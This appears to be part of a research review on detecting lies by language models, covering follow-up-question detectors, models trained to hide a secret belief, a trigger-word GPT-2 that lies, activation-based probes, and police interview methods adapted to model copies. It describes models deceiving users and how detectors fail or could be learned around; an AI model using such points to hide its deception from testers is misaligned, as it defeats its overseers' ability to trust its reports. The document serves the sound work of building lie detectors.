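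The signal would at least be easy to collect, because a user who can see neither the reasoning nor the token count could still time the reply. Response time tracked the token count very closely for the two models that ran on the researchers' own computers (correlations above 0.97) and fairly closely for the one they reached over the internet (0.78). Morales and colleagues also cite Taylor and Bergen, who found longer reasoning when four models, including GPT-OSS, misrepresented their own actions without being told to deceive. This behavior is closer to the lies a tester wants to catch, though Taylor and Bergen noticed the pattern in an analysis after the fact.

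### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

An older method uses the model's behavior after a suspected lie rather than its reasoning. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, wrote 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some were about lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some were simple facts ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and some had no right answer, including questions in an invented language. The researchers asked the model each question straight after the suspected lie, resetting the conversation to that point before asking the next one. A logistic regression, trained on 1,792 lies and truths from GPT-3.5, estimated from the answers the probability that the model had lied.

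Pacchiardi and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly when asked normally. The table gives the detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Kind of lie | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about topics new to the detector | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3, trained to lie (four versions) | 0.94 to 1.00 |
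| LLaMA-7B, trained to lie (five versions) | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, playing a role with a reason to lie | 0.76 |
| A model agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The fourth row matters most, because nobody told the model to lie. In one scene it played a salesperson selling unhealthy dogs. In another, police asked it about a burglary committed by people who would take revenge if it talked. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of about 1, or 69% correct for an unbiased judge. In the last row the detector did worse than chance, but it reached 0.74 when it used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of the answers alone.

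Interviewers ask unexpected questions about a suspect's story, so a liar has to invent details that an honest person could remember. Pacchiardi and colleagues' questions are also unexpected, such as one about Venezuela after a lie about a dog, but they aren't about the story. They require no invention and are as easy for a liar as for anyone else, so they don't add to the model's load or test its preparation. The equivalent with a human suspect would be to ask the thief whether he prefers tea or coffee and infer from his answer that he lied about being at the cinema.

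The detector seems to pick up whether the model is inclined to keep lying. Its scores correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It raised false alarms when a model had been told to lie but had not yet lied, and it missed lies when the model was told, after lying, to be truthful for the rest of the conversation. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still rated it as honest. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't understand why questions without a right answer reveal lies in several unrelated models.

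This makes the method fragile, because a model could learn to answer irrelevant questions the same way whether or not it had just lied. The question about the cinema exit doesn't have this weakness, since an honest witness can still say where the exit was however well liars learn to behave. Even in 2023, GPT-3.5 never admitted lying when asked directly, and it stuck to its lies in more than 80% of follow-up questions.

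### Models with a secret

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested detectors of this kind on newer models. They began with a problem that affects almost every such experiment, the difficulty of knowing whether the model is lying at all. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and it might instead have come to believe the claim or learned to produce the sentence with no belief behind it. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

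They therefore trained 13 models of their own, whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They trained one to believe its user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb and explained why in its reasoning. When asked whether it knew the user's sex, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and then denied it.

The detectors did well on models that were merely told to lie. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to improve as the models became more capable. Performance fell sharply on the models trained to keep a secret. The two earlier detectors, one based on Pacchiardi and colleagues' method and the other a probe of internal activity, scored 0.50 and 0.52 in balanced accuracy (the average of a detector's accuracy on truths and on lies). A new probe, trained on the model's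 activity as it answered a follow-up question about whether it had lied, reached 0.65. A second language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had given it an advantage by selecting models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

A detector that picks up a general disposition to lie would probably miss a model that is honest about everything but one secret. That may explain part of the fall, but not all of it, because Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.98 when GPT-3.5 lied about only one topic. Whether a model lies because of a prompt or because of its training may matter more. Cooney and colleagues' trained liars were all versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, so other trained liars might be easier or harder to catch.

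Asking a model directly whether it lied does not consistently improve lie detection. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes adding a short exchange after a model's answer, before a probe reads the model's internal activity. In the exchange, the user asks whether the answer was truthful and the model says yes. With Llama models, this improved detection greatly on one set of lies, slightly on another and not at all on a third. With Qwen models, it made detection worse.

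### Mistakes that look like lies

Both methods described so far need examples of known lies. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for lies that models tell with no instruction or obvious reason to do so. They gave 16 models puzzles about who can contact whom. Each puzzle listed facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and asked whether the first person in a chain could reach the last. In some puzzles one link was missing, so the answer was no. The chains had 3 to 80 people, so the researchers could adjust the difficulty to the model.

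Wu and colleagues gave the model a puzzle with a missing link, then one half as long that depended on the same link. If the model wrongly said yes to the long question but correctly said no to the short one, they counted this as deceptive behaviour. They borrowed the idea from Vrij and colleagues' work on cognitive load, and reasoned that an easy question is more likely to bring out what a model believes. A second score measured whether the model's errors leaned consistently toward inventing links or toward overlooking them. Both scores rose together as the puzzles became harder.

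Neither score separates a lie from a mistake. A model that guesses on the long question and always gets the short one right would produce the suspicious pattern half the time. With ten people in the chain, GPT-4o produced it 28% of the time and GPT-4.1 27%, which guessing could explain. GPT-4.1-mini produced it 62% of the time, so it systematically favored the wrong answer on the long question. But a model that fails to track a long list and defaults to treating the chain as complete would also do that, and would get the short question right because the gap is easier to detect there. Wu and colleagues concede that the inconsistency score alone can't distinguish deliberate deception from a lack of ability. They think the two scores together can, but this kind of shortcut would raise both.

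Another of their results also suggests that the contradictions were mistakes rather than lies. They added a sentence to the puzzles in which the user said he strongly suspected that a path existed and was counting on the model to find it. This gave a model inclined to please a reason to lie. The sentence made GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2-9b lean further toward inventing links, but it barely changed how often they contradicted themselves, which depended far more on the number of people in the chain. If contradictions came from lies, a reason to lie should have produced more of them.

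The length of the models' reasoning doesn't settle the question either. On puzzles with 40 people and a missing link, Qwen3-235B's reasoning averaged 29,337 characters overall, but only 6,484 when it went on to contradict itself. In those cases it then wrote 24,865 on the easier follow-up, so it seems not to have checked its work. Qwen3-30B, by contrast, wrote twice as much reasoning for wrong answers as for correct ones on complete chains of 40 people. Wu and colleagues treat both patterns as signs that deception takes mental effort. Neequaye found the same problem in research on people, where almost any result can fit the theory. Difficulty alone also had a large effect. Qwen3-235B wrote nearly six times as much for a chain of 80 people as for a chain of 10, while the largest gap Morales and colleagues found between lies and truths was about threefold.

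A better test would hold the difficulty constant and vary only the reason to lie. A tester could also let the model reason for longer, which should correct mistakes but not necessarily lies. This might still mislead, because longer reasoning may also make a model more honest.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A tester who has a model's parameters can look for the effort of lying inside it. As a language model reads and writes, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and stacking the lists gives a large table. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, measured how far the table can be compressed into its eight strongest patterns:

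residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + … + σₙ)

Here σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. A residual rank of 0.16 means that 16% of the total strength lies outside the eight strongest patterns. Residual rank measures how varied the activity is, regardless of its total strength. Nyoma proposes that a model holding both a truth and a falsehood should have more varied activity than one holding only one.

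To separate lying from being wrong, Nyoma trained one small model (GPT-2) to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another to give only wrong answers. Both produced the same false statements, but the first had also learned the truth. The first model's residual rank was 0.165 when it lied, compared with 0.077 for the second model and 0.076 for honest answers.

In a later test, two instruction-following models played a bluffing game. To win, each had to make the user believe something false, and it could choose its own lie. Qwen-7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3, a Microsoft model, on 11 of 35. For all 35 lies across the two models, the model's residual rank was higher than when it answered the same question truthfully for a teammate. Telling the model to make the lie sound natural didn't remove this difference.

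Longer prompts also raise residual rank, and instructions to lie tend to be longer than plain questions. Nyoma checked this on a smaller Qwen model instructed to lie, by repeating the word "Note:" before the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The residual rank of honest answers rose from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies, so length explained about a quarter of the gap. The check is lenient, because repeating one word adds little variety to the activity, while a real instruction contains many different words. Length matters less in the bluffing game, where the two prompts were nearly the same length. The prompt telling the model to conceal its lie was longer, though, and Nyoma does not claim that concealment caused the further rise.

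A larger problem is that one prompt told the model to deceive and the other told it to help a teammate. A difference in internal activity may come from reading those instructions, whatever the model then says. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of confusion in eight existing probes, each of which failed at least one of three tests. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that responds to obedience instead of truth will rate the wrong answer as honest.

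Von Klinski and colleagues used a control that would suit a test of residual rank, though they did not run that test. They placed a true answer and a false answer after the same prompt, so only the answer differed. Nyoma kept only the lies, but could also have compared them with the truthful answers a model gave despite being told to bluff.

In the smallest model, wrong answers also had a higher residual rank than honest ones (0.208 against 0.176), so the measure partly tracked uncertainty. The largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters. Nyoma's method picks the lie out of a pair, so a tester also needs an honest answer to the same question. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which the developer and anyone who can download the parameters have, but a customer who talks to the model over the internet does not. An outside interviewer would therefore need the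 developer's cooperation to test the most capable commercial models.

### Police methods without a machine trial

No experiment published up to October 2026 seems to have measured how many of a language model's lies are caught by any of three police interview methods: asking for the story in reverse order, withholding evidence until the model has given its account, and questioning separate copies and comparing their answers. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists cross-examination over several turns and consistency tests among the ways to detect deception, but these are looser than the police methods.

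Several projects come close to testing these interview methods on language models. In a scene from *PRISON* (2025), language models play a police officer and two suspects. The officer notices that one suspect, Jack, keeps prompting the other, Jessica, and that their story clashes with a statement from a third person, Anna. Without mentioning the clash, he tells Jessica to answer alone and asks for the name of a café. Jack's private reasoning mentions that they have rehearsed it. The scene has elements of separate questioning and withheld evidence, but it doesn't measure how accurately they expose a lie. For *Can Deception Detection Go Deeper?* (2024), GPT-4 wrote both sides of mock interrogations to produce dialogues for a dataset, with the officer knowing only part of what the suspect had done. Li and colleagues had chatbots play guilty suspects to train human interviewers.

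*LM vs LM* (2023) comes closest to cross-examination, though the aim was to catch factual errors, not lies. One model questioned another about a claim, asking six or seven questions on average, and then judged whether the claim was correct. Between 9% and 15% of the examinations ended without a verdict. Some false claims went undetected because the questioned model gave other wrong answers that agreed with them, as a careful liar would try to do.

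How well each method would work on a model probably depends on which limit in the liar it relies on. Reverse-order recall seems the least promising. Once a model has told its story, the text is in its context window, and reversing it is mostly copying, whether the model is honest or lying. An interviewer could instead ask for the reversed story first. A lying model with room to reason would probably draft the events forwards and then reverse them, so the lie might take a few hundred extra tokens but produce no mistakes. Without that room, the N-back results suggest that a lying model would make mistakes, but an honest one might too.

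Unexpected questions should work better if the tester stops the model from reasoning in writing and asks for details that take many steps to work out from the false account. The tester must also make sure that an honest model could look those details up.

Withholding evidence requires only that the model not know what the interviewer has seen, so it is the method most likely to carry over. A trial could give an agent a job on a computer whose activity a separate machine records. In half of the runs, the agent would have a reason to do something forbidden and hide it. An interviewer who had seen the record would ask for a free account, then ask neutral questions about particular files and times, and reveal the record last. The trial would count contradictions per liar and per truth-teller, as Li and colleagues did with people. The liars could write down every fact they wanted to hide, like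 the thief with his list of ten, but they still wouldn't know what the interviewer had seen. A model that suspects everything is recorded might confess early or deny very little, which would make the method look weak as a detector even though it got the truth out.

Copies of a model are easier to separate than suspects, and a tester can question more than two. Suppose an interviewer asks 20 isolated copies for a detail that a shared false story wouldn't cover. Lying copies will tend to guess alike because they are the same model. Suppose each has a 70% chance of giving the most popular answer, while honest copies with the same log each give the right answer 95% of the time. The chance that at least 18 of the 20 agree is then about 92% for honest copies and 4% for lying ones, so this test distinguishes them far better than comparing two copies would. But if the model always invents the same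 detail, the lying copies will all agree and the test will fail.

### Asking again

Most of these designs depend on resetting the model to an earlier point in the conversation, which a police interviewer can't do with a suspect. A tester who reveals evidence too early can return to the moment before the disclosure and try a different question, whereas a detective can't make a thief forget the camera footage. Pacchiardi and colleagues used resets to ask each of their 48 questions as if it were the first, so that no answer could influence the next. Resetting also lets a tester find out which order of questions works best on a given model, which researchers on human suspects can study only by recruiting new people for each order.

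Repeating interviews can lead to false accusations. If an honest model mistakenly contradicts the evidence in 5% of interviews, a tester who runs 20 interviews and treats any contradiction as proof of lying will accuse it 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A better test compares how often the model contradicts the evidence with how often it does so when it has nothing to hide.

To learn that rate, a tester can record the same model telling known truths. Walczyk's group could ask a person only a limited number of such questions, but a model can answer thousands. Von Klinski and colleagues asked a model each question five times in its ordinary assistant role and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They treated the consistent answer as the model's default belief and counted any contradiction of it as a lie, even if the model was playing a flat-earther. *Audits Need Access, Data,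 and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right.

A baseline also lets a tester set how many honest answers the detector may flag. Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier test of a probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of truths. They found an error in the code that set the threshold, and the catch rate fell to 73.2%. Even at that rate, if 1% of answers were lies, about 40% of the answers the probe flagged would be lies, compared with 3% of those flagged by a human observer who is right 76% of the time. This advantage holds only for lies told on instruction, and Cooney and colleagues' results on models trained to lie suggest that it wouldn't carry over to them.

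These tests depend on knowing when a model is lying, which is hard to establish. Wu and colleagues object that a model's answer to a neutral question can't be assumed to be honest, because models may deceive without any prompting. A tester can look up the answer to a trivia question but not to a question about the model's own aims, where a lie would matter most. Cooney and colleagues call the problem circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test models only from liars that somebody can already catch in at least one setting.

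A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Twenty identical conversations in a row could be a clue if it can remember them. Resetting works only where the tester controls everything the model can read. An agent that keeps notes between conversations may have recorded the last interview, and clearing its context window won't erase those notes or restore any files it deleted.
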